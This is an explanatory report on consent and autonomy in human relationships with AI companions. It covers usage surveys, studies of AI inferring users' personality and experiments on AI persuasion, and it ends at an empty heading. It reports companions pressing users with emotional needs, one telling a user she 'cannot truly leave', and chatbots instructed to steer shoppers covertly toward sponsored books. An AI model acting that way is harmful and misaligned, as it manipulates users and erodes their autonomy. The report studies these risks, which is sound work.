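# Consent and autonomy in relationships with a more persuasive AI partner

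## The question and the background it needs

An AI companion is an AI system with which a person has an ongoing friendship or romance. Most companions run on large language models, programs that learn from text to write replies in ordinary language. The company that runs a companion, called the provider, can change or end it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) places this power outside the relationship, where the user cannot hold the provider accountable for using it. In 2024, the AI researchers Pataranutaporn and Mahari asked in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* whether people can meaningfully consent to such relationships. They described companions as both "superior and submissive" and thought that this combination might make consent illusory. They added that for many people the alternative to an AI partner is nothing at all.

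In familiar unequal relationships, such as that of a teacher and a student, the party with more power also gives the orders. An AI companion may know more than its user and argue better, but the user often picks its name and manner, decides when they talk, and can delete it. A lack of alternatives also complicates consent, since a lonely person may accept terms she would otherwise refuse.

This report is about the human's consent. Some users also worry about the companion's consent. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, quotes a member who hoped for a romance but did not want to "force it". Whether an AI system can consent to anything is a separate subject.

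### What companions are and how many people have one

Some companies build and market chatbots as companions; Replika and Character.AI are the best known. Others sell general assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which some people then treat as friends or partners. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), defines the two kinds separately but concludes that policy gains nothing from the distinction, because the risks come from the language models and design features that both share. A May 2026 survey found that 83% of the Americans it classed as companion users had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while 8% had used Character.AI. In this report, "companion" therefore means any AI system that a person treats as a friend or partner, whatever the provider sold it for.

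Estimates of how many people have an AI partner vary widely with the question asked. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, reports that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. Far fewer adults say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice (10%) or for companionship (4%), according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. The share who use them for emotional support or advice rises to one in five among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

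The May survey, from Elon University in North Carolina, produced a much larger number. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its definition was broad, covering anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves. Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, report that 66% of this group had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. The share who saw AI as a friend also depended on the wording. Asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. When a different question offered "just a tool" as an answer, only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante".

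Multiplying these shares by the 27% gives an estimate that 5% to 8% of American adults online regard an AI as some sort of friend, and 2% to 3% have recently had a romantic chat with one. These figures are close to Pew's 4% for companionship, and they still amount to millions of people.

Teenagers and young adults report more use of AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. In most of the countries, respondents more often rated this companionship as middling than as good or bad. Those who had used AI this way were also lonelier, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness leads people to AI companions or using them makes people lonelier.

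The same survey is relevant to the remark about having no alternative, because about 93% of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the remaining 7% used a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have such a friend. So most young users are not choosing between an AI and nobody, though some may be. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), a software engineer named Rob says he turned to an AI girlfriend while he was caring for two sick relatives and his family and other supports were failing him. If a good friend had offered to meet for lunch and talk, he would have gone.

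### How the relationships begin

Many people with an AI partner say they never looked for one. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people whose relationships had lasted between 4 and 28 months. None had meant to start a romance with an AI. Three had begun with practical tasks such as job applications, and four with creative ones such as writing and role-play. A married woman in Massachusetts, whom Tait calls Vera, first used AI to work out the calories in her dogs' food. About two years later she and a customised version of Claude declared their love, which she says "just kind of happened".

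These stories may not be fully candid or typical. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found the same account repeatedly in the 1,506 top-ranked posts they analysed, and they read it partly as self-presentation, because members look less desperate if they fell in love by accident than if they went looking for a substitute. Lee and colleagues found their interviewees through similar communities and on TikTok, so their sample leans towards people who are committed to the relationship and willing to talk about it. We can't tell from either study what share of all such relationships began by accident. Some clearly began deliberately, since people also download apps that are sold as girlfriends.

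We usually think of consent as an answer to a proposal, but a relationship that grows out of help with a job application may never have included one. The user agreed to terms of service for a writing tool. Sometimes the AI made the first move. Several people in Lee and colleagues' study said their companion suddenly called them "wife" or "husband", and they dated the relationship from that moment.

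Human friendships also form gradually, without anyone deciding to start them, and people don't generally think this makes them invalid. If it is more troubling with an AI companion, the reason must be some difference between the person and the AI.

### Capability asymmetry

Critics worry most about capability asymmetry, a large gap between two parties in knowledge, persuasive skill, or how well each can model the other.

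Knowledge is the simplest of these. A companion built on a current language model can discuss tax law, drug interactions and attachment theory in one evening, which few of its users could do. Modelling someone means predicting what they will think, feel and do, and it depends as much on the flow of information as on intelligence. In the Elon survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, while users learn rather little about how the system works. JCOTS notes that even developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will answer. In the same survey, 39% of companion users felt that AI understood them better than most people do, but that feeling is weak evidence of good modelling. Ryan Boyd, a computational social scientist whom Tait interviewed, holds that the sense of being seen comes entirely from the human, and that chatbots mostly reflect back what people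 tell them.

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication, whether the methods are fair or unfair. Researchers can measure any gap in persuasive skill between AI systems and humans by comparing them in experiments.

The three abilities, knowing a lot, predicting a person and persuading them, often occur separately. A medical encyclopaedia contains a great deal of knowledge but has no model of its reader. A husband of thirty years may be able to predict his wife's every reaction but not persuade her, and a swindler can persuade investors while knowing very little about finance. A companion's wide knowledge therefore doesn't show that it can also read or sway the person who talks to it. An asymmetry in these abilities also isn't wrong in itself, since patients go to doctors because doctors know more than they do.

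### Consent and autonomy

Consent changes what other people may do. A surgeon who operates without it, for example, commits assault. Valid consent is agreement that gives this permission, and it is usually thought to have three conditions, all of which appear in the Nuremberg Code of 1947 on medical experiments. The person must have capacity, meaning that she can understand the decision and weigh it. She must have the relevant information. And she must agree voluntarily, without coercion or other influence that takes away her control over the decision. Most adults who use AI companions meet the first condition. The second is less certain, because a user may know that she is talking to a machine but not what the provider trained it to achieve. Most of the argument is about the third. Nobody forces a person to talk to a companion, so the dispute is over subtler pressures, especially manipulation.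 Manipulation is influence by wrongful methods, and people disagree about which methods are wrongful.

Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and decisions. It is broader than consent, which applies to a particular act at a particular time, because it describes how a person lives over months and years. A man might validly agree to every month of a subscription and, after three years, have a life he would never have chosen. Another might buy something foolish under pressure and still be largely in charge of his life. Influence alone cannot destroy autonomy, since we all took our values from parents, friends and books. Lee and colleagues interviewed one person who had left a religion and credited the companion's influence. We cannot tell from the change alone whether the conversations helped that person think or did the thinking for them.

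### Three decisions

Discussions of consent to AI relationships tend not to distinguish between the decisions to enter the relationship, to stay in it, and to act on what the partner says.

Pataranutaporn and Mahari's question, as worded, is about entering a relationship with an AI partner. The stories above suggest that the decision to enter may be the hardest one to locate, because a person can make it in small steps over months.

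Staying is different because the person now knows what the relationship is like, but is also attached. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes companions that often expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for looking after them. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Participants in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) controlled the prompts and settings and generally felt that they directed the relationship, but one recalled her companion telling her that the autonomy had always been on its side, "because you cannot truly leave me". It remains unclear how many users feel bound to stay in these ways. When the Elon survey asked companion users how much they would miss talking to AI about personal matters, 24% said a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Leaving would be a small loss for most people in that group, though the group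 is broad and includes many who only wanted entertainment.

Acting on what the partner says affects the rest of a user's life most. Among the companion users Rainie and Husser surveyed, 41% had used AI to help them explore major financial questions, 39% career or education questions, 31% family issues and 30% legal issues. The survey question did not cover whether they took the advice. Many were at least inclined to, since 46% trusted the information and advice they got from AI completely or a lot.

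A user's decisions to enter the relationship, stay in it and act on the companion's advice have to be judged separately. Someone may have entered freely and now find it nearly impossible to leave. Someone else may stay freely but make a bad investment because the companion misled her. Entering and staying involve permission, because the user lets a provider charge her, hold her confidences and address her as a lover. Acting on advice often involves no permission. For example, a woman who declines a job neither needs nor gives it, so the three conditions of valid consent barely apply, and the question is whether the decision was hers in the sense that autonomy requires.

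### The case of Mara

In an invented case, Mara, who is 44, has talked to an AI companion every night for fourteen months. After talks with it, she renews a costly subscription, turns down a job in another city and moves 20,000 pounds into a fund the companion praised. She says each choice was her own.

The renewal is a decision to stay and an agreement with the provider, which gains from it directly. The job is hers to refuse, and her refusal binds nobody else. The investment is also an agreement, but with a third party, the fund, and it rests on advice that may have been good or bad. The recommendation could have been honest or manipulative whether the fund doubles in value or collapses.

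Several missing facts could each change the verdict. The companion may have pressed Mara to refuse the job, or it may only have listened while she talked herself out of it. The provider may or may not earn a commission from the fund. Mara may have shown the idea to a friend or an adviser first, or to no one.

Her own statement deserves weight because she knows things about her reasons that no observer does, but it could mean two things. She may mean that nobody forced her, which is true on these facts. Or she may mean that her choices came from values she held before the fourteen months began and would still stand by if she saw exactly how the companion had influenced her. She could be sincere about the second claim and still be mistaken.

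## Who has the advantage over whom

A surgeon knows far more than her husband about surgery, but this gives her little power in the marriage. Few of their shared decisions depend on surgery, and if he needs an operation he can ask another surgeon. Knowing him well gives her much more power. If she knows what he is ashamed of, what he does when he fears she will leave, and at what point in an argument he gives in, she can use that when they decide where to live, whom to see and how to spend their money. He also has no other expert on himself to consult. She needs the same knowledge to be a good wife, because it lets her comfort him and tell when he wants to be alone.

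A husband and wife usually know each other well enough after some years that each can hurt the other, and each can often tell when the other is trying to get something from them. If only one partner can predict what the other will think, feel and do, only that partner has this protection. A gap in the ability to predict each other therefore matters more in intimacy than a gap in general knowledge. General knowledge still matters when a partner doubles as an expert. Mara put money into a fund her companion had praised, and a gap in financial knowledge could be enough to put her at a disadvantage there.

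### How a companion builds a model of its user

A language model by itself retains nothing between replies. Each time the user writes, the companion's software sends the model the recent conversation and some instructions, and the model bases its reply on both. To carry information into later conversations, the software saves facts or summaries and adds them to the text it sends. One of the 30 interviewees in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, all of whom had a romantic or otherwise intimate relationship with an AI, described her companion's memory as a limited bank of summaries of their earlier talks.

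Users give their AI companions a great deal of information about themselves. One interviewee's conversations with her companion ran to more than five million words. Another's companion scolded her for overworking, demanded her smartwatch data and remarked on her fast heart rate.

A model can also respond to things the user never stated. It has learned from text how people's writing varies with their mood and character, so it can answer an anxious person in a way that suits her even if nobody has recorded that she is anxious. The provider can separately profile her by using other software to analyze her stored conversations and compare her with other users.

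A companion's memory often fails, though. Interviewees described companions that forgot names and shared events. One user invented a car crash followed by amnesia to avoid admitting that the software had lost the earlier conversation. A companion may therefore have less information about its user than the user believes.

The user has much less information. She can use her own experience to predict a human partner. For example, she knows what jealousy is like, so she can guess what a jealous husband will do. That guess is unreliable when an AI companion writes that it is jealous, because the sentence may come from the persona's script, the model's training or something she wrote herself. She normally cannot see the provider's instructions or what it trained the model to achieve. She does learn the companion's habits, and a long-term user may predict its replies fairly well until an update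 changes them.

Technical access doesn't necessarily fix this. One interviewee built her AI companion together with her girlfriend and ran it on her own equipment. The program stopped working soon after the couple broke up, and she attributed the failure to the companion's feelings about the breakup.

### How well machines judge people

In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a computer model's judgments of personality with those of friends and relatives. They used data from 86,220 volunteers who had taken a 100-question test of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model predicted the volunteers' scores from what they had liked on Facebook, while friends and relatives judged the same people with a 10-question form. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges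 of personality than friends* (2015), the model needed 10 Likes to be more accurate than a work colleague, 70 to outdo a friend or roommate, 150 a family member and 300 a spouse. The average user had about 227, so a typical spouse was still slightly more accurate than the model.

The computer was only slightly more accurate than friends. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, compared with 0.49 for friends, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. If scores on a trait follow a bell curve, a judge with correlation *r* who has to pick the higher scorer of two random people will be right with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. That is 69% for the computer and 66% for a friend, compared with 50% for random guessing.

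The contest also favoured the computer, which had learned to reproduce this particular test, while the human judges had only a tenth as many questions in which to express what they knew. Five numbers also leave out much of what a spouse knows. But the computer's success on another measure is harder to dismiss. Its judgments predicted things such as substance use and physical health better than friends' judgments did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings.

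Tests of language models have produced conflicting results. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' scores agreed with people's self-ratings about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better, and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. A University of Michigan press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports a sample of over 160 people and presents the models as often better judges than friends or family. However, the study took its benchmarks for friends and family from earlier research and did not collect new ratings from them.

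Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got much weaker results from 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. The correlations between their three models' predictions and the speakers' own answers never exceeded 0.27, which is equivalent to 59% in the guessing game. When they varied the length of the text for one model, the full interview gave no better correlations than a medium-length extract. Their results may be weaker than those of Wright and colleagues partly because they measured each trait with only two questions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, also failed to get reliable predictions, using essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. They tested GPT-4, which often declined to answer, and four small models.

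Ordinary chatbot conversations are closer to the data a companion has. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained small models to sort the users into three levels on each personality trait. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the best accuracy was 61% and that longer histories improved accuracy. Random guessing among three equally common levels would get 33%. Accuracy also depended on the topic, and in chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy on extraversion was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. A provider could run this kind of analysis on its records even if the companion never used the results.

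Unlike a program that only reads old records, a companion can also ask questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot hold 20 short conversations with each participant on topics such as a recent mistake or a favour someone had asked for. A second model then scored the transcripts. The scores' correlations with a standard questionnaire ran from 0.38 to 0.58, or 62% to 70% in the guessing game, though these figures are rough because there were only 33 participants. In an earlier experiment that Di Cursi and colleagues review, GPT-4 judged people best when instructed to assess their personality in conversation, and worst when it acted as a neutral assistant. A companion that its provider has designed to ask questions will probably learn more than one that waits for requests.

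Participants in the study by Matšenas and colleagues rated the chatbot's profile as accurate as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5 for both, even though the two gave significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion. People can evidently feel well described by a profile that is only roughly right. This is one more reason to doubt that users who feel an AI understands them better than most people do can reliably judge how well it models them.

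Few studies directly compare an AI with a real partner. According to Di Cursi and colleagues' summary of a study of 155 Czechs, both their partners and strangers who read their writing judged them more accurately than GPT-4 did, although the study itself described the model as competitive. GPT-4 is now old, and most of the other tests also used small or ageing models, so they probably understate what current systems can do.

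Unlike personality, emotions change by the hour. Language models are good at answering general questions about emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models five standard tests. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. A typical question asks what a man is most likely to feel when his unpleasant supervisor leaves. Answering "relief" requires knowledge of people in general, but an AI companion has to work out what a particular user feels at that moment, which may not be what most people would feel.

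*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared models' readings of recorded speech with what the speakers reported feeling. On unscripted monologues, the models could hardly tell how calm or excited people felt. Their agreement with speakers on how positive or negative the speakers felt was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, but it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the passages of greatest personal significance. A language model had estimated which passages those were, so the result needs checking, but it suggests that an AI companion reads people best on the subjects they most want to talk to it about.

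A model's reading of someone's emotions can also convince people even when it is wrong. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), three experts chose between the emotion a writer had disclosed and the one a language model had inferred from the text. Two chose the model's answer more often, and the third more often chose the writer's. If experts can prefer the model's answer to the writer's, a user who is unsure what she feels might also accept the model's answer over her own.

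None of these tests measured the ability that would matter most for influence, which is predicting what a particular person will do if the companion says one thing rather than another. A companion could know that Mara is agreeable and a little anxious without knowing which remark would make her turn down a job. After fourteen months, though, the records hold far more than her traits. They may include many occasions when she changed her mind, along with what the companion had just said.

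### Rosenberg's list of asymmetries

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, augmented-reality researcher Louis Rosenberg (2026) gives the most detailed list of the advantages an AI agent may have over the person it talks to. He wrote about assistants and virtual salespeople in smart glasses, not romantic partners, and he argues that the seven advantages he lists are likely but does not measure them. Most of them also apply to AI companions, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

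| Asymmetry | What Rosenberg expects | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | The agent has a profile of the user, who sees only an invented persona | Some: models infer personality moderately well, with conflicting results |
| Emotional | The agent reads the user's feelings, while its own displays are fabricated | Some: fair on personally important subjects, poor on others |
| Continuity | The platform learns which tactics work on this user | Conjecture |
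| Information | The agent picks out facts faster than the user can check them | Breadth of knowledge is plain; selective use is conjecture |
| Strategic | The agent has a deeper range of persuasive tactics than any human | Experiments on persuasion test this in part |
| Intelligence | The agent reasons and plans better than the user | Strong on many benchmarks, untested inside relationships |
| Authority | The user defers to an agent she believes to be smarter | Surveys find trust, which is weaker than deference |

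Rosenberg imagines a shopper who meets a series of virtual salespeople and doesn't realise that they all draw on the same record of her. The user of a companion, by contrast, talks to one named character and usually knows, and hopes, that it remembers her. She is better informed than the shopper but has more reason to confide. The system might use what she confides to work out how to influence her, which would be troubling. This is technically plausible, but none of the studies above tested for it.

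Being cleverer or better informed would not help a user overcome two items on the list. She cannot read a companion's feelings from its emotional displays if they don't express any, and she cannot get to know the person behind a persona if there is no person. These gaps would remain even if the companion were a poor judge of her.

### The user's power over the companion

Some philosophers think the human, rather than the AI, has too much power in the relationship. In *Romantic Love Between Humans and AIs* (2021), Andrea Klonschinski and Michael Kühler offer a feminist critique of the AI lover that exists to satisfy its user. They argue that such a lover is servile and therefore not an equal partner.

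Several people in *The AI Amplifier Effect* described having power over their AI companions. One called herself the director and her companion the actor, and she rewrote or regenerated his replies when he left the storyline, which she could not have done with a human partner. Another said she could turn her companion on or off at any moment. A third described the relationship as one of master and servant, admitted that she often bullied her companion over small things, and enjoyed his constant apologies.

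As attachment grew, some users stopped wanting this control. One interviewee began with strict prompts (the written instructions that set a companion's character) but came to feel that giving her companion any prompt was "like bullying him", so she deleted them. Six of the 30 interviewees emptied their prompts because they wanted to treat the companion as an independent person. One man felt that abandoning his companion would be irresponsible. Another participant often found herself apologising to a companion that demanded commitments from her, and said she was losing her sense of agency.

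Six other interviewees doubted that such relationships last, and one of them said she could disconnect at any time. Based on the durations listed for each participant, these six had been with their companions for a median of 6.5 months, compared with 10.5 months for the six who had emptied their prompts. The difference is consistent with control weakening over time, but the groups are tiny and overlap, and people who were more attached from the start would also have stayed longer. The researchers relied on what people remembered and did not follow them over time. They also recruited mainly on one Chinese social media platform, and nearly all the participants were women.

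Emptying the prompts may not give the companion the freedom these users intended. Once a user's own instructions are gone, the provider's training and instructions shape the replies, along with whatever the software has stored about her. She has given up some of her control, mostly to the provider.

Even full control over a companion's instructions gives a user limited protection from being hurt by it. One woman based her companion on a man who had rejected her, and wrote into the instructions that he did not like her. When she asked whether she could be his girlfriend, the companion said no, and she felt rejected again even though the answer followed from her own instructions.

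### Whether both can hold at once

Both asymmetries can hold at once. The user has power over whether the companion exists and how it behaves, while the companion may have the advantage within the conversation, in what it knows and how well it can predict her. Human relationships sometimes combine the two. A rich old man can dismiss his private secretary at any time, but if she reads his letters to him, manages his diary and is the only person he talks to most days, she may have more influence over his decisions than anyone in his family. His right to dismiss her protects him only if he knows when to use it, and he relies largely on what she tells him to judge that.

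Unlike the secretary, who has interests of her own that we would suspect her of pursuing, a companion may have no aims that conflict with its user's. In that case, it would not use its better model of the user against them. But the provider has interests, and an advertiser might too. The companion's advantage is more worrying when someone who gains from the user's decisions can direct how the companion uses it.

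The user's controls also differ in how much they reduce the companion's advantage. Changing a companion's name or manner doesn't affect what it knows about the user. Deleting its memory directly reduces its advantage, if the provider really erases the data, but an attached user may feel that she is destroying her partner. Talking to a friend before a big decision is less painful and gives her a view the companion didn't help form. Mara could delete her companion tonight, but she may never think it worthwhile if she discusses her doubts with no one else.

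## How persuasive AI systems are

An AI system could be very persuasive and still be a poor judge of people, so researchers test persuasive skill separately. They usually ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation with a persuader, then compare the change with that of people who talked about something unrelated. They give the result in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages or between two positions on a scale from 0 to 100, so a move from 40 to 45 is a shift of 5 pp.

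*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven early studies, with 17,422 participants and models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and found that the average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was close to zero. Results varied widely between studies, apparently depending on the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

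### Champions and professionals against AI

Newer models have been more persuasive than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each person rated a proposal about UK policy, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was an AI or a human. For comparison, other people chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

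The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders, and all but the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How they qualified | Pay and preparation | Average shift they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | Representative UK sample | £12 an hour; £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | Best of 1,154 online workers over four rounds | £24 an hour; about £8 extra per conversation | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
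| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour; about £8.50 extra per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK fundraising firm, with a median of 10,000 career conversations | £140 an hour; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 percentage points on average. The debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue best, and every other persuader, including the AI, had to use the same ones. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

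Coaching helped the debaters only a little. Forty-three of them returned and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said instead. Their effect rose to 9.7 pp, an improvement too small to distinguish from chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared only conversations from the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 pp before the coaching and 4.1 pp after it. (The 4.6 pp in the table pools three experiments.)

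The rules of the contest may have slowed the humans down, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing until the other person had replied. The canvassers also had to type, though their work is mostly talking to people in person.

### Why the AI did better

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It was still as persuasive as elite debaters who had trained against it. The restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

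Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive than humans because it supplied more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The groups differed in other ways too, so this does not prove that the extra claims caused the greater persuasion. But once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

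The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also barely noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. Feeling well informed after a long talk with an AI is therefore not evidence of being well informed.

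### Actions, and what remained after some months

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by five of the same researchers, found that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Conversations full of information were better at changing opinions but no better at getting people to act. A large change in someone's opinion is therefore poor evidence that she will act on it, and she may act without having changed her opinion much.

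In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action directly. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each person being persuaded a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate, in whole or in part, to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that decisions about fractions of a pound may not tell us much about real donations. The objection is fair, since it's easy to give away part of a pound you received a few minutes ago.

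Most of the effect on opinions faded within months. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

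This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a companion that its user talks to every night, because nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen such an effect. A short-lived change of opinion can also lead to a lasting decision. A woman persuaded to turn down a job may want it again months later, after someone else has been hired.

### Steering a purchase

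In the experiments so far, the AI argued openly for a position. A companion whose provider earns money from recommendations might steer users less openly. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American ebook readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

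Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
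| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade made a large difference with all five models. Only 22% of the people who talked to the openly persuading chatbot noticed any bias, although those who did could usually name the right books.

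Other research also suggests that people are bad at noticing influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people gave similar ratings for likeability and convincingness to a neutral chatbot and to one that pushed them to change their moral judgements. The study presents this as evidence that they were unaware of the influence, but these ratings measure awareness only indirectly.

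The tactics help explain why shoppers noticed so little. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but praise did not distinguish the successful conversations from the rest. Success was most strongly associated with adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. The chatbots rarely made things up, so a shopper could have checked every statement about the book she bought, found them all true, and still missed how the chatbot had steered her.

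After shopping, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search-page group, the share barely changed.

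Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because most people who kept a book stood by their choice once they knew. But about two thirds of the participants in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Many participants probably did not care much which book they had chosen, which would make them easy to steer and unlikely to feel wronged.

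### Whether telling people helps

The warning and the labels in the book experiment lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 pp, a difference that could be due to chance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a clearer result with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 pp without a label and by 13.1 pp with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone had already realised that they were talking to an AI, so the label added no information. A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose. The chatbot moved this group by 6.3 pp, about half as much as the others.

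Shoppers in the book experiment also knew that the chatbot would promote some products, but they did not see how it would do so. Knowing about a commercial motive may therefore not be enough. The studies also differed in subject, politics in one and shopping in the other, and either difference could explain the results. A companion's user already knows that she is talking to an AI, so a reminder of that will probably not protect her. Seeing the provider's instructions might help, though Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people could get used to such notices, and half the effect remained in their experiment.

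### What an average says about one person

If 100 people talk to an AI and their average support for a policy rises by 13 percentage points, each of them may have moved by 13 points. The same average could also occur if 13 people went from complete opposition to complete support while the other 87 did not move, or if some people moved away from the AI's position and others moved further towards it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares an average shift of about 10 points to someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it. This illustrates the size of the shift well, but an average does not show that any particular person moved that way.

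Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human groups. Slightly more than half of the opponents therefore did not switch to supporting it, even after talking to the most persuasive partner. Some of those who did switch might have done so even after a conversation about something else.

The book experiment permits a more exact statement, because people either chose a sponsored book or did not. With the persuading chatbot, 61.2% chose one. The neutral chatbot shows that about 26.8% would have done so without persuasion. Even if all of these people are among the 61.2%, the remaining 34.4% chose a sponsored book only because the chatbot persuaded them. Taking the percentages as exact, the share of sponsored choices that the persuasion brought about is therefore at least

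(61.2 − 26.8) / 61.2 = 56%.

If we know only that a woman used the experiment's chatbot and chose a sponsored book, the chance that its persuasion made the difference is between 56% and 100%. The upper limit is 100% because the chatbot may have put off everyone who would have picked a sponsored book anyway. The experiment cannot show which buyers would have chosen differently without the persuasion, and she may not know herself. Further information could change the estimate a great deal, for instance if she had been meaning to read that novel for years.

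### Disputes over measurement

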